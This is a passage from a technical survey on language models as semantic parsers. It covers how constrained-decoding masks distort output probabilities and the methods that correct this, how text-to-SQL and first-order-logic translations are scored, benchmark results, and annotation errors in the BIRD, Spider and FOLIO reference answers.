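If a parser always takes the most probable token and its output would have been valid anyway, the mask doesn't change the output, because every token in it is allowed and remains the most probable. Most users want a single answer, and this will often be the case for them.

If the model's first choice is invalid, the mask may not lead to its second choice. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to call a function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives 57.44% to matrix_rank, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, and 0.20% to matrix_power, which does something else. The mask allows "matrix" because matrix_power starts that way. It then blocks "rank", which leaves "power" with nearly all the probability at that step. The wrong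 function ends up with 57.70% and the right one with 20.12%, although the model had rated the right one 96 times as probable as the wrong one.

The distortion matters most when someone compares two valid outputs, such as the two formulas for an ambiguous sentence. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a small example in which the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then stops in the right place with probability 0.1. It starts with "b" 40% of the time and then continues validly with probability 0.01. The original probabilities of the two outputs are therefore 0.06 and 0.004, so among valid outputs "a" should get 94% and "ba" 6%. Masking gives them 60% and 40%. If these were the different-exams and one-exam formulas for "Every student passed some exam", a model with a strong preference would look nearly undecided. Counting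 the formulas in a large masked sample would not help, since the sample has the same bias.

With only two known candidates, one can avoid this problem simply by computing the model's unmasked probability for each complete formula and comparing the two. This works whenever the valid outputs are few enough to list.

Even the true conditional distribution gives the model's probabilities for valid strings, which may differ from its probabilities for interpretations. Suppose a model usually writes the one-exam formula with EXISTS, but the grammar accepts only ∃. Conditioning on validity discards the probability of every formula written with EXISTS, so the one-exam interpretation looks less likely than it was in the model's original distribution.

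### Correcting the bias

One way to correct the bias is to weight each masked output by the product of its allowed shares, which the decoder already has. In the binary example, 100 comes up half the time with a weight of 1/4, and each of the others comes up a quarter of the time with a weight of 1/2, so all three end up at 1/8. Sequential Monte Carlo applies this weighting during generation. It extends several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel, and at each step it copies those with large weights and drops those with small ones. In Dang and colleagues' test on 500 Spider questions, Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary masking scored 59.8% with one particle and 67.2% with eight, which requires generating eight queries instead of one.

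The method needs fewer particles if the initial choices are better. Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. It is a much simpler statistical model, and a program can calculate its probability of reaching a valid ending. Combining the two models gave 69.1% with eight particles, about ten more correct answers than ordinary masking. With one particle the score was 56.2%, lower than with ordinary masking. Their stricter mask, without the hidden Markov model, reached 69.0% with eight particles and almost no extra computation, so the simpler method looks like the better choice for SQL.

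Other methods estimate Φ from sampled outputs. ASAp, an algorithm by Park and colleagues, starts with ordinary masking and updates its estimates after each output. After producing 00000, which Mixtral gives a tiny probability, it lowers its estimate for an opening 0. With enough samples, it converges on the true distribution. But it has to encounter each kind of invalid continuation before it can correct for it, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that this becomes very slow when there are many. In a test in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output on a full SQL grammar.

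AdapTrack makes a similar correction within a single output by backtracking. When "rank" is blocked, it recalculates the probability of "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so it almost always deletes "matrix" and tries another beginning.

SHIM, a system by Özgü and colleagues, does the learning in advance. It lets the model write 1,000 outputs without a mask, labels each as valid or invalid, and trains a small model to predict validity from the parser's current position and the candidate token. Nie and colleagues tested an estimate that takes less compute and looks only one token ahead.

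| Correction | Gain over ordinary masking | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-token lookahead (Nie and colleagues) | Misplaced probability on a bracket test fell from 42% to 36%; worse on some JSON formats | Under 1% of speed |
| Exact Φ (Nie and colleagues) | Same test: from 42% to 1.4% | Feasible only for small or simple grammars |
| AdapTrack (Li and colleagues) | Correct function names from 18% to 55% on an artificial test and from 36% to 49% on real code; HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 64% to 69% | Regenerates text whenever it goes back |
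| Hidden Markov model (Dang and colleagues) | Spider accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight particles | 3 to 10 times as slow as unconstrained generation |
| SHIM (Özgü and colleagues) | Four to five times closer to the true distribution on 14 small grammars | Up to five minutes of training per grammar, plus the 1,000 outputs; 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking |

SHIM takes the least compute of these methods, but there is little evidence that it works for SQL. Özgü and colleagues tested it on four Spider queries. It came closer to the true distribution than masking did on three of them, but was further from it on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

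### Drafting first

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) keep the mask unchanged but let the model answer freely first. The model then rewrites its answer under the mask, with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the required format more probable, so the mask has less to block. In one example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with only the answer. With the mask alone, it replies 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it writes a draft first, it gives the correct answer, 14.

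Across six models and four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On FOLIO's logic problems, all six models improved by 1 to 12 points, though the best reached only 31.5%. The method requires a second round of generation, which a smaller model can do.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses under masking mainly to renormalisation, the rescaling of the remaining tokens' probabilities after the mask rules out invalid ones. On a set of 500 maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the JSON format, and 47.6% when a mask enforced it. But a format with room only for the answer also prevents the model from working through the problem first, which probably accounts for much of the drop. Letting the model write a draft without the mask first removes both problems.

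This clearly helps when a question has one right answer, but it can hide the ambiguity of an ambiguous sentence, because a draft usually settles on one interpretation and the final output follows it. In the equation example, the probability of the answer 14 after the draft was close to 1. The model's uncertainty appears as differences between drafts, so measuring it takes many drafts for the same sentence.

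## How a translation is scored against a reference answer

A scoring rule decides whether a parser's output counts as the same as the reference answer. The better decoding methods for SQL gain a few points of accuracy on Spider, and changing the scoring rule can change a score by more than that. Because the same meaning can be written in many ways, a strict rule rejects correct translations that look different from the reference, but loosening it lets in wrong translations that resemble the reference.

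### Comparing the text of two queries

Exact match requires the output to have the same text as the reference query. Software usually tidies both queries first. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, a benchmark of questions about business databases, put everything in lower case, standardise the spacing and the tables' nicknames, and sort the selected columns. This rule almost never accepts a wrong query, but it rejects right ones all the time. Here are two ways to ask for the latest date in a table of transcripts:

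```
SELECT transcript_date FROM Transcripts
ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1;

SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM Transcripts;
```

Two queries can find the latest date in different ways. One sorts the dates from latest to earliest and keeps the top row, and the other takes the maximum. If the table has rows and no dates are missing, they return the same value, but exact match counts them as different. On *ESQ-Bench*, fewer than 7% of GPT-4o's queries matched the reference text, although 57% to 80% of those that ran returned the same rows as the reference.

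Spider's official rule is looser. It splits both queries into clauses and compares the two sets, so clause order does not matter. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, examined the rule on the output of 21 systems. It did not check constants, so a query for 2022 could pass when the question was about 2023. A bug also made it ignore the conditions that join tables. Even after they fixed the bug and dealt with the constants, the rule wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

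### Comparing results on one database

Execution accuracy compares only the two queries' results, so differences in wording do not matter. Its weakness is luck. Suppose the question is "Which states did orders come from in 2023?" and the Orders table contains three rows:

| order_id | year | state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | TX |
| 2 | 2023 | OH |
| 3 | 2022 | TX |

The reference query and the parser's query differ by one word:

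```
SELECT DISTINCT state FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;

SELECT state FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

Both queries return TX and OH, because no state has two orders in 2023, so the parser's query scores a point. If the table had a fourth row, another 2023 order from Texas, the reference query would still return TX and OH, but the parser's query would return TX twice, and counting its rows would give three states instead of two. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) describes a query with the same error. It lacked a necessary DISTINCT, but execution accuracy accepted it because the benchmark's database had no duplicates.

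Some versions of the rule would accept the query even with the fourth row in place. *UniQL* (2026) points out that software in the style of BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions over 95 databases, converts results into unordered sets, which discards repeated rows and row order. *UniQL* keeps repeats, and keeps the order when the query specifies one.

Execution accuracy also rejects answers that most users would accept. In an example from *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026), a user wants the names and full street addresses of schools where two enrolment counts differ by more than 30. The reference query returns each school's name and street. A system called MAC-SQL found the right schools and returned the name, street, city and zip code, which is arguably a better reading of "full street address". Its answer scored zero, as a query that returned unrelated schools would have.

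Malekpour and colleagues suggest giving partial credit. Execution precision is the share of the returned cells that are correct, and execution recall is the share of the reference's cells that the query recovered. MAC-SQL's query has a precision of 0.5, because two of its four columns match, and a recall of 1. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

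To test the idea, they put single errors into BIRD's reference queries. Execution accuracy was zero for all of them. The average F1 was 0.72 when a column was missing and 0.05 when the whole WHERE clause was missing. Swapping one calculation for another, such as a sum for an average, still scored 0, so partial credit helps little with questions whose answer is one number. It also doesn't catch queries that return the right answer by luck, so the query without DISTINCT would get full marks on the three-row table.

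### Comparing results on many databases

A single database on which two queries give different results proves that they differ in meaning. No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent, but running both on many well-chosen databases comes close. Zhong and colleagues built such a test suite for each of Spider's 1,034 development questions:

1. Their software makes "neighbours" of the reference query by changing one detail at a time. It might replace "age at least 34" with "age over 34", or drop a condition. Each query had 94 neighbours on average.
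2. It fills 1,000 databases per schema with random values, along with constants from the query and values close to them.
3. It keeps a database only if the reference query and some neighbour give different results on it, and no database kept so far separates those two.

An output counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference on every database in the suite, which contains 42 databases on average. One neighbour of the query about states is the same query without DISTINCT, so the software would look for a table in which a state repeats.

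The random databases separated more than 99% of neighbours from their references, whereas Spider's original databases failed to separate 5%. Across the 21 systems, accuracy was on average 6.5 points higher on the original databases than on the suites, and 11 points higher on the hardest questions, because some wrong queries happened to return the same results as their references on the original databases. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that the suites accepted and Spider's official rule rejected, and all 100 were right.

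Scoring with these suites still produces errors. "Dogs younger than average" and "dogs no older than average" give different results only if some dog is exactly of average age, which rarely happens in random data, so a query that confuses them can pass. Random data can also be unrealistic. A person would treat "team A won" and "team A scored more points" as the same condition, but a random database may contain a game in which team A scored more and lost. A query that uses one condition would then fail if the reference uses the other.

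### Asking a model to judge

A language model can score translations more flexibly. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), GPT-4o compared each query's result with the reference result and sorted it into one of six categories. It agreed with human evaluators more than 97% of the time.

Alrashed and colleagues needed a flexible judge because their queries contain instructions to a language model. For example, to count the positive reviews of a film, the database runs a model on each review. The reference query instructed the model to determine whether the review is positive, and it counted 9. The parser's query used the prompt "Is this review positive?" and counted 11, including all of the original 9. Both queries are reasonable, but execution accuracy marks the parser's query wrong because the counts differ.

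Their method compares the queries in layers. It splits each query into an ordinary SQL part and a part that uses a model, runs both, and gives the results to a judge model. The judge rates each layer and the whole query from 1 to 5, and an overall score above 3 counts as correct. They compared this and other methods with their own manual verdicts on two database systems:

| Method | Agreement, BigQuery | Agreement, ThalamusDB |
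|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 52.8% | 26.7% |
| Judge imagines a small test database | 77.8% | 73.3% |
| Judge explains both queries, then compares them | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| Layered comparison | 97.2% | 93.3% |

The percentages correspond to 35 of 36 queries and 14 of 15, so the results are promising but based on very little data. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote and judged the queries, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

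The judge that made up a test database included duplicates in it and caught the missing DISTINCT, but it rejected about a third of the correct queries. When the judge that explained the queries was also shown their real results, it accepted a query that wrongly removed duplicates, because the results happened to be the same. Showing a judge the results can therefore reintroduce the false matches that execution accuracy allows.

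A model can also judge a query without a reference. Deployed systems need this because, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes, nobody has written a reference query for a question that a user has just asked.

### Comparing two formulas

Comparing formulas as text has the same problem as comparing queries as text, and giving partial credit for similar text can be worse than giving none. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the short runs of symbols that two texts share. Suo and Emami (2026) rewrote reference formulas in a different notation without changing their meaning, and the rewritten versions averaged only 0.49 out of 1. Wrong formulas that turned "every" into "some", which changes one symbol, scored higher on average than those that lost a condition, which removes several.

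A solver can instead compare the formulas' meanings, as in CLOVER, by searching for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are logically equivalent. In principle the solver could run forever on some pairs, but Suo and Emami had no timeouts in 14,293 checks on one of their test sets.

Logical equivalence accepts every correct rewriting and rejects every error, provided that both formulas use the same vocabulary. Take the reference formula for "Every student passed some exam":

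∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

The table compares the reference with five possible outputs, none of which has the same text. The last column gives the LE score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Output | Right? | Equivalent to the reference? | LE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (¬Student(x) ∨ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| ∀x (Pupil(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | Yes | No | 1 |
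| ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) | Yes | No | 0.875 |
| ∃x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | No | No | 1 |
| ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y))) | Yes, if everybody passed the same exam | No | 0.75 |

### Why the names matter

The formula with Pupil fails because the solver does not know that pupils are students. It can describe a situation in which Ana is a student who passed nothing and there are no pupils. The reference is then false and the output is true. If somebody added the premise ∀x (Student(x) ↔ Pupil(x)), the two formulas would be equivalent. PassedSomeExam needs a longer premise:

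∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

Writing such premises for every output would amount to grading the translations by hand. The problem is also common. When Suo and Emami let GPT-4.1 and a smaller model choose their own predicates, 71% to 78% of the translations used a different vocabulary from the reference.

Matching the symbols automatically is unreliable. Vossel and colleagues match names by spelling, counting the letters that must change to turn one into the other. By this measure Teaches is one letter from Reaches, while Student is far from Pupil even though the two words can mean the same thing. Even identical names can differ in meaning, since Passed(x, y) could mean that x passed y or that y passed x. Two formulas can be compared fairly only if they share a signature and each symbol has a stated meaning, such as "Passed(x, y): student x passed exam y". Brunello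 and colleagues call a signature with such meanings a labelled signature.

In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello and colleagues divide the task into ontology extraction, which is choosing the symbols and stating their meanings, and logical translation, which is writing a formula with them. Earlier benchmarks scored both together, which helps explain why one estimated GPT-4's accuracy at about 52% and another at about 80%. They recommend giving the model the labelled signature (the symbols with their meanings) and scoring its formula only by logical equivalence to the reference.

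Supplying the model with a list of symbols makes the comparison sound, but it leaves half of the task, choosing the vocabulary, untested. Brunello and colleagues found no work that scores this choice directly. Researchers usually take a correct formula as evidence that its symbols were adequate. The supplied list also gives the model a hint, as it did in Vossel and colleagues' test.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* adds tests in which the model judges formulas instead of writing them. In one, it picks the reference from a set that includes up to eight altered copies, each with a single change, such as ∀ to ∃ or an extra negation. In another, it ranks formulas by how close they are to the sentence. The reference and an equivalent rewriting should come top, and two versions of its negation should come bottom. The software generates the altered formulas afresh, so a model gains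 less from having memorised the public dataset.

### The LE score and missing quantifiers

The LE score was meant to give partial credit for translations into logic. It pairs the predicates of the translation with those of the reference formula in whichever way gives the highest score. It then ignores the quantifiers and variables, treats each predicate as a statement that is true or false, and lists every combination of truth values. The score is the share of combinations in which the two formulas have the same truth value.

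For the output with PassedSomeExam, the reference becomes Student → (Exam ∧ Passed) and the output becomes Student → PassedSomeExam. Passed is paired with PassedSomeExam, and Exam has no partner. The formulas disagree in only one of the eight combinations of truth values, where Student and Passed are true and Exam is false, so the output scores 7/8 although nothing is wrong with it.

The formula that begins with ∃x gets full marks because it differs from the reference only in a quantifier. But it is true if at least one thing either is not a student or passed some exam, so the existence of a chair is enough to make it true. This is a serious gap because quantifiers are widely thought to be the hardest part of first-order logic to get right. When Suo and Emami changed the main quantifier of correct formulas, the LE score distinguished the originals from the altered versions no better than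 chance. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, average LE scores stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 for four models on two datasets, while the share of logically equivalent formulas ranged from 72% to 94%.

### Preserved entailment

Some benchmarks avoid comparing formulas. FOLIO labels each conclusion as true, false or unknown given its premises, and a translation counts as correct if a theorem prover's verdict matches the label. The parser can choose any vocabulary as long as it is consistent.

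A right verdict is weak evidence of a right translation, as GPT-4's formulas about Karen's downloads showed. Suppose the premises are "Every student passed some exam" and "Ana is a student", and the conclusion is "Ana passed some exam". The conclusion follows whether the first premise means that all the students passed the same exam or allows them to have passed different ones, so the verdict does not show which meaning the model chose. A model that wrote Failed instead of Passed in every formula would also get the right verdict, because the prover attaches no meaning to the names. A single wrong formula can make the verdict wrong, just as ten can. A correct translation can also get the wrong verdict if the label depends on background knowledge that the text leaves out.

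### Quizzing a formula with a prover

Suo and Emami's metric, SIV, gives partial credit without ignoring quantifiers. It derives a quiz from the reference formula. Some of the statements in the quiz follow from the reference, so a correct translation must imply them too. Others are stronger than the reference or contradict it, so a correct translation must not imply them. A prover checks each one. The score is

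2a ÷ (a + b + c)

where b is the number of required statements, a is how many of them the translation implies, and c is how many forbidden statements it implies.

Their example is "Every car has a black, round wheel". The five required statements are the full formula and four weaker ones, such as "for every car there is a black wheel". One of the three forbidden statements is that everything, car or not, has a black, round wheel. A translation that leaves out "black" implies three of the required statements and none of the forbidden ones, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The two required statements it fails to imply both mention blackness, so a developer can see what went wrong.

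To compare SIV with human judgment, Suo and Emami collected 434 translations by GPT-4.1 and a smaller model. A language model screened them for errors, and an expert checked everything it flagged. They then tested the metrics on the 185 translations whose vocabulary could be matched to the reference. Given a random correct translation and a random incorrect one, SIV scores the correct one higher 84% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 80% for the LE score and 79% for logical equivalence. Only 10 of the 185 translations were incorrect, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

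SIV was clearly better at showing how bad an error was. On average, it gave correct translations 0.80 and those with major errors 0.20, while the LE score gave them 0.89 and 0.62. But SIV gave correct translations with unfamiliar vocabulary only 0.29 on average, along with a warning that the symbols did not match. It also gave a perfect score to a translation that turned "if" into "if and only if", because no statement in the quiz covered that error. Suo and Emami then wrote a statement that covers it.

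*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) instead turns formulas into graphs and scores features such as the part of the formula each quantifier governs. Its equivalence check uses a fixed set of rewriting rules, so it can miss equivalences a prover would find.

### One reference for every sentence

All of these rules assume that one reference answer, or one label for a conclusion, determines what is correct. Even the judge models in Alrashed and colleagues' tests were given the reference query. The assumption fails when the reference is wrong, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) documents this problem. It can also fail when the reference is right. For the exam sentence, a model that uses the supplied vocabulary properly can still write the one-exam formula. The solver correctly reports that this formula is not equivalent to the reference, and the test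 records an error.

Zhong and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty with queries. A system asked "Who is the oldest person?" could reasonably return everyone's name and age, starting with the oldest, but this answer would be wrong when scored against a reference query that returns one name. They suggested collecting several reference queries for each question, as researchers already collect several reference translations in machine translation.

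## What the benchmark scores show, and how reliable the reference answers are

Most of the evidence about language models as semantic parsers comes from SQL, where scores have risen quickly. SQL experts have since found mistakes in many of the reference answers, which makes a high score harder to interpret. The evidence for logic is more limited, but some of the models' apparent failures there also turned out to be errors in the reference answers.

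### Scores on SQL

Spider 1.0, released in 2018, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 86.6% on it. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) still uses Spider's 2,147 test questions as a second check, after the harder BIRD.

BIRD's databases hold 33.4 GB of real data from more than 37 professional fields, and the entries are often in odd formats. Many questions also need background knowledge, which a written hint supplies. In one example from the BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the hint is that only the owner of an account can take out a loan, so the query needs the condition account.type = 'OWNER'. Developers can see the 1,534 development questions, but the BIRD team keeps the test questions hidden and runs the test itself. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the test.

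On BIRD's hidden test, Codex scored 36% in early 2023 and GPT-4 scored 55% that summer. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), which generates many candidate queries and chooses among them by tournament, reached 81.67% in September 2025. BIRD has a separate track for single models, which Google Cloud describes as restricting complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent software. An earlier Google system scored 76.13% on it. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% in June 2026, against about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The article ranks Gemini-SQL2 first on BIRD, which must mean the single-model track, since *Agentar-Scale-SQL* scored higher.

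The databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* come from real business applications. They often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution can run to over 100 lines of SQL. When the benchmark was released, it had 632 problems, and o1-preview, the strongest model XLANG Lab tested, solved 17.1% of them. By May 2026 the top system on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard scored 90.31%.

These two figures come from different tasks. The original problems were whole workflows. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 self-contained questions, each with documentation for its database, and they all run on the commercial database system Snowflake. The change of task explains little of the rise, though, because o1-preview also appears on the Snow list, with 23.58%. Better models and better software around them both contributed:

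| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the ReFoRCE agent software | o1-preview: 31.26% | o3: 62.89% |
| The agent software, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Spider-Agent: 25.78% | WindAgent: 61.43% |

Older methods fail almost completely on this list. With GPT-4o, DAIL-SQL scored 2.2% and DIN-SQL scored zero, probably in large part because they were designed for databases whose whole schema fits in a prompt.

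BIRD's test answers are secret, but in December 2024 XLANG Lab published the expected answers to every question in its own benchmark so that developers could score their own systems. A team can adjust its software until it produces those answers, and this may account for some of the 90.31% score.

Systems that score well on one benchmark can score poorly on another. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) tested several systems on a corrected part of BIRD and on the 135 Spider 2.0 questions that use the database system SQLite. GenaSQL, running on GPT-5.2, scored 84.9% on BIRD and 34.8% on Spider 2.0. A Qwen model that Zhu and Choi trained scored 88.8% and 37.0%.

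All of these benchmarks give the parser one complete question at a time. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) instead tests models in exchanges of several turns. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one version of the test and 17.00% in the other.

### Scores on logic

Translation into logic has no comparably established leaderboard, and its datasets vary in quality. Brunello and colleagues list seven that pair English sentences with formulas. Human experts wrote the roughly 3,800 pairs in FOLIO. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 28,000 pairs in MALLS, and people checked 1,000 of them for use as a test set. A rule-based program produced the 100,000 pairs in Text2log.

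The FOLIO paper estimates GPT-4's accuracy at about 52%, or 62% with worked examples in the prompt, while the MALLS paper estimates it at about 80%. Much of this gap comes from the scoring. FOLIO's score depends on a prover's verdict about a whole story, which has about five premises and a conclusion. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each formula right, it would get all six right only about half the time. The LE score used for MALLS rates each formula separately and is much more lenient.

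The MALLS references also have a problem of their own. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* quotes the instructions given to the people who checked them. If a sentence had no explicit word such as "every" or "some", either quantifier was acceptable. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the instructions approved a formula meaning that at least one such turtle exists. They also approved

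∃x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

which is true as soon as there is one thing that is not a turtle. A model that learned to write this would score well on the test and be useless to a theorem prover.

Brunello and colleagues therefore left MALLS out of their test. They used 1,565 premises from FOLIO and 159 sentences from the Grade Grinder Corpus, a collection of exercises from a logic course. The Grade Grinder files have never been public, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. They ran their three tasks on both datasets: writing a formula with the symbols supplied, picking the right formula from a set, and ranking formulas by how close they are to the sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the Grade Grinder score before the FOLIO score.

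| Model | Writes the formula | Picks the right formula | Ranks the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94 / 80 | 100 / 95 | 89 / 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 / 73 | 88 / 89 | 32 / 44 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 / 74 | 98 / 94 | 57 / 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 / 72 | 96 / 92 | 46 / 57 |

These models were small or inexpensive even in 2025, and the prompts had no worked examples, so current models should do better. The models differ most clearly in their ranking scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote 84% of the Grade Grinder formulas correctly but ranked the candidates correctly for only 32% of the sentences, which suggests that it often produced a correct formula without reliably distinguishing its meaning from that of similar ones. o3-mini did well on all three tasks, so its scores don't raise the same doubt.

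All four models scored 11 to 14 points lower on FOLIO than on the Grade Grinder sentences, though the latter include formulas that challenge advanced undergraduates. To find out why, Brunello and colleagues read the 302 FOLIO premises that both GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini got wrong in all five runs. In 93 cases the reference itself was wrong. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO has

∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

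This formula has the same fault as the turtle formula. o3-mini correctly wrote ∧ in place of the arrow, but the test marked it wrong. The 93 errors make up 6% of the premises, and there are probably more among the premises that nobody reread. Olausson and colleagues had earlier found errors in about 11% of FOLIO's validation set.

Errors like these also complicate comparisons between general models and specially trained ones. Vossel and colleagues fine-tuned a Flan-T5-XXL that, when given the exact list of predicates, reached 70% on MALLS and Willow, a similar dataset, beating GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Its advantage may come partly from skill at logic and partly from having learned the datasets' conventions.

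### New combinations of familiar words

A model can do well on sentences similar to its training data and still fail when familiar words appear in a new arrangement. A person who knows "jump" and "twice" understands "jump twice" immediately. Researchers test whether models can handle new arrangements by keeping some out of the training data. SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018) pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions, COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) pairs English sentences with logical forms, and CFQ (Keysers et al., 2020) pairs questions, mostly about films, with database queries.

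The neural networks of the time did very well on familiar arrangements and badly on new ones. Large language models closed that gap in 2022, when researchers at Google prompted them to break each sentence into simpler parts and translate those first.

| Test | Networks trained on the task, familiar arrangements | Same networks, new arrangements | Language model prompted to work in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
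| SCAN, longer commands | 99.8% | 21% | 99.7% |
| COGS | 96–99% | 16–35% | 99% |
| CFQ | over 95% | under 20% | 95% |

These tests use small artificial vocabularies and no longer challenge strong models. Abstract Meaning Representation, which records a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts, proved harder. In the graph for "The boy wants to go", the boy is linked both to the wanting and to the going. Ettinger and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 and its predecessors could imitate the format but almost never produced a fully correct graph, even with examples in the prompt. Specially trained parsers recovered about 85% of the links in the reference graphs. Writing these graphs requires a large inventory of numbered word senses and many conventions for using them, so a model can interpret a sentence correctly and still get its graph wrong. The 2023 result is weak evidence of what current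 models can do.

### Checking the SQL references

The most thorough check of SQL benchmarks comes from Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They examined BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 498 distinct development questions, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public. They worked in three steps:

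1. A program based on OpenAI's o3 model ran up to 30 rounds of queries against each database to test the reference, then wrote a report on any problem it found.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every report of a fault, and all four discussed the cases on which the two disagreed. For specialist topics they consulted outside sources.
3. When they found a type of mistake, they searched for it in other questions about the same database. For BIRD they also included 161 faulty examples that the company Arcwise had reported.

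They found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider examples (62.8%). Some examples had more than one error.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | The question asks for utility patents, and the query includes all patents | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | An event's budget is spread over several rows, and the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
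| The annotator lacked specialist knowledge | The query leaves out racing drivers marked "+1 Lap", who finished the race one lap behind the leader | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

A single error in a reference query can make a correct parser disagree with it. One Spider question asks for the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query contains ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5), but this Snowflake function takes the longitude first, so the query retrieves the weather in northwestern Ukraine.

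Errors in the hints are harder to notice, because a parser that follows a wrong hint can still match the reference query. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, and its hint equates those grades with "K-12". K-12 also includes kindergarten, so the reference query ranks schools by a total that includes younger children.

Some questions are ambiguous about the form the answer should take. For seven of the Spider questions, a query passed only if it removed quotation marks from the text. The questions did not mention this requirement, so understanding them better was not enough to pass.

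### Correcting the references

To measure how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's development set and corrected every error they found. They changed 48 of the examples, revising the reference query in 41, the question in 19 and the hint in 17.

In six cases the researchers also changed the database so that wrong queries would no longer return the right answer by luck. One question asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times that were stored as text, and sorting text puts "11:00" before "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. The database had no lap long enough to expose the mistake, so they added an imaginary driver with a lap of eleven minutes. They also rewrote the question, since there have been many French Grands Prix.

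They then used both versions to test all 16 systems from the BIRD leaderboard that had public, working code. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve systems improved and four got worse, with relative changes ranging from a 7% loss to a 31% gain.

| System | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
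| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | – | one place lower |
| MAC-SQL | – | 29% higher, in relative terms | 14 | 5 |
| GSR | – | 3% higher, in relative terms | 4 | 13 |
| Contextual-SQL | – | lower | 1 | 7 |

Twelve of CHESS's answers became correct when only the reference query changed, and in 11 of those cases its original query already agreed with the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the annotators had omitted DISTINCT and counted the same thing several times. Another 14 of its answers became correct after the researchers also revised the question or hint, so part of the gain comes from clearer questions. SFT CodeS-15B lost two points because it had omitted DISTINCT in the same places as the annotators.

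The small sample cannot account for most of the change in rankings. With only 100 questions, each is worth a full point, so some reshuffling among systems with similar scores is inevitable. But the ranking on the original sample was similar to the ranking on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was only 0.32, weak enough to be due to chance.

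### How common the errors are

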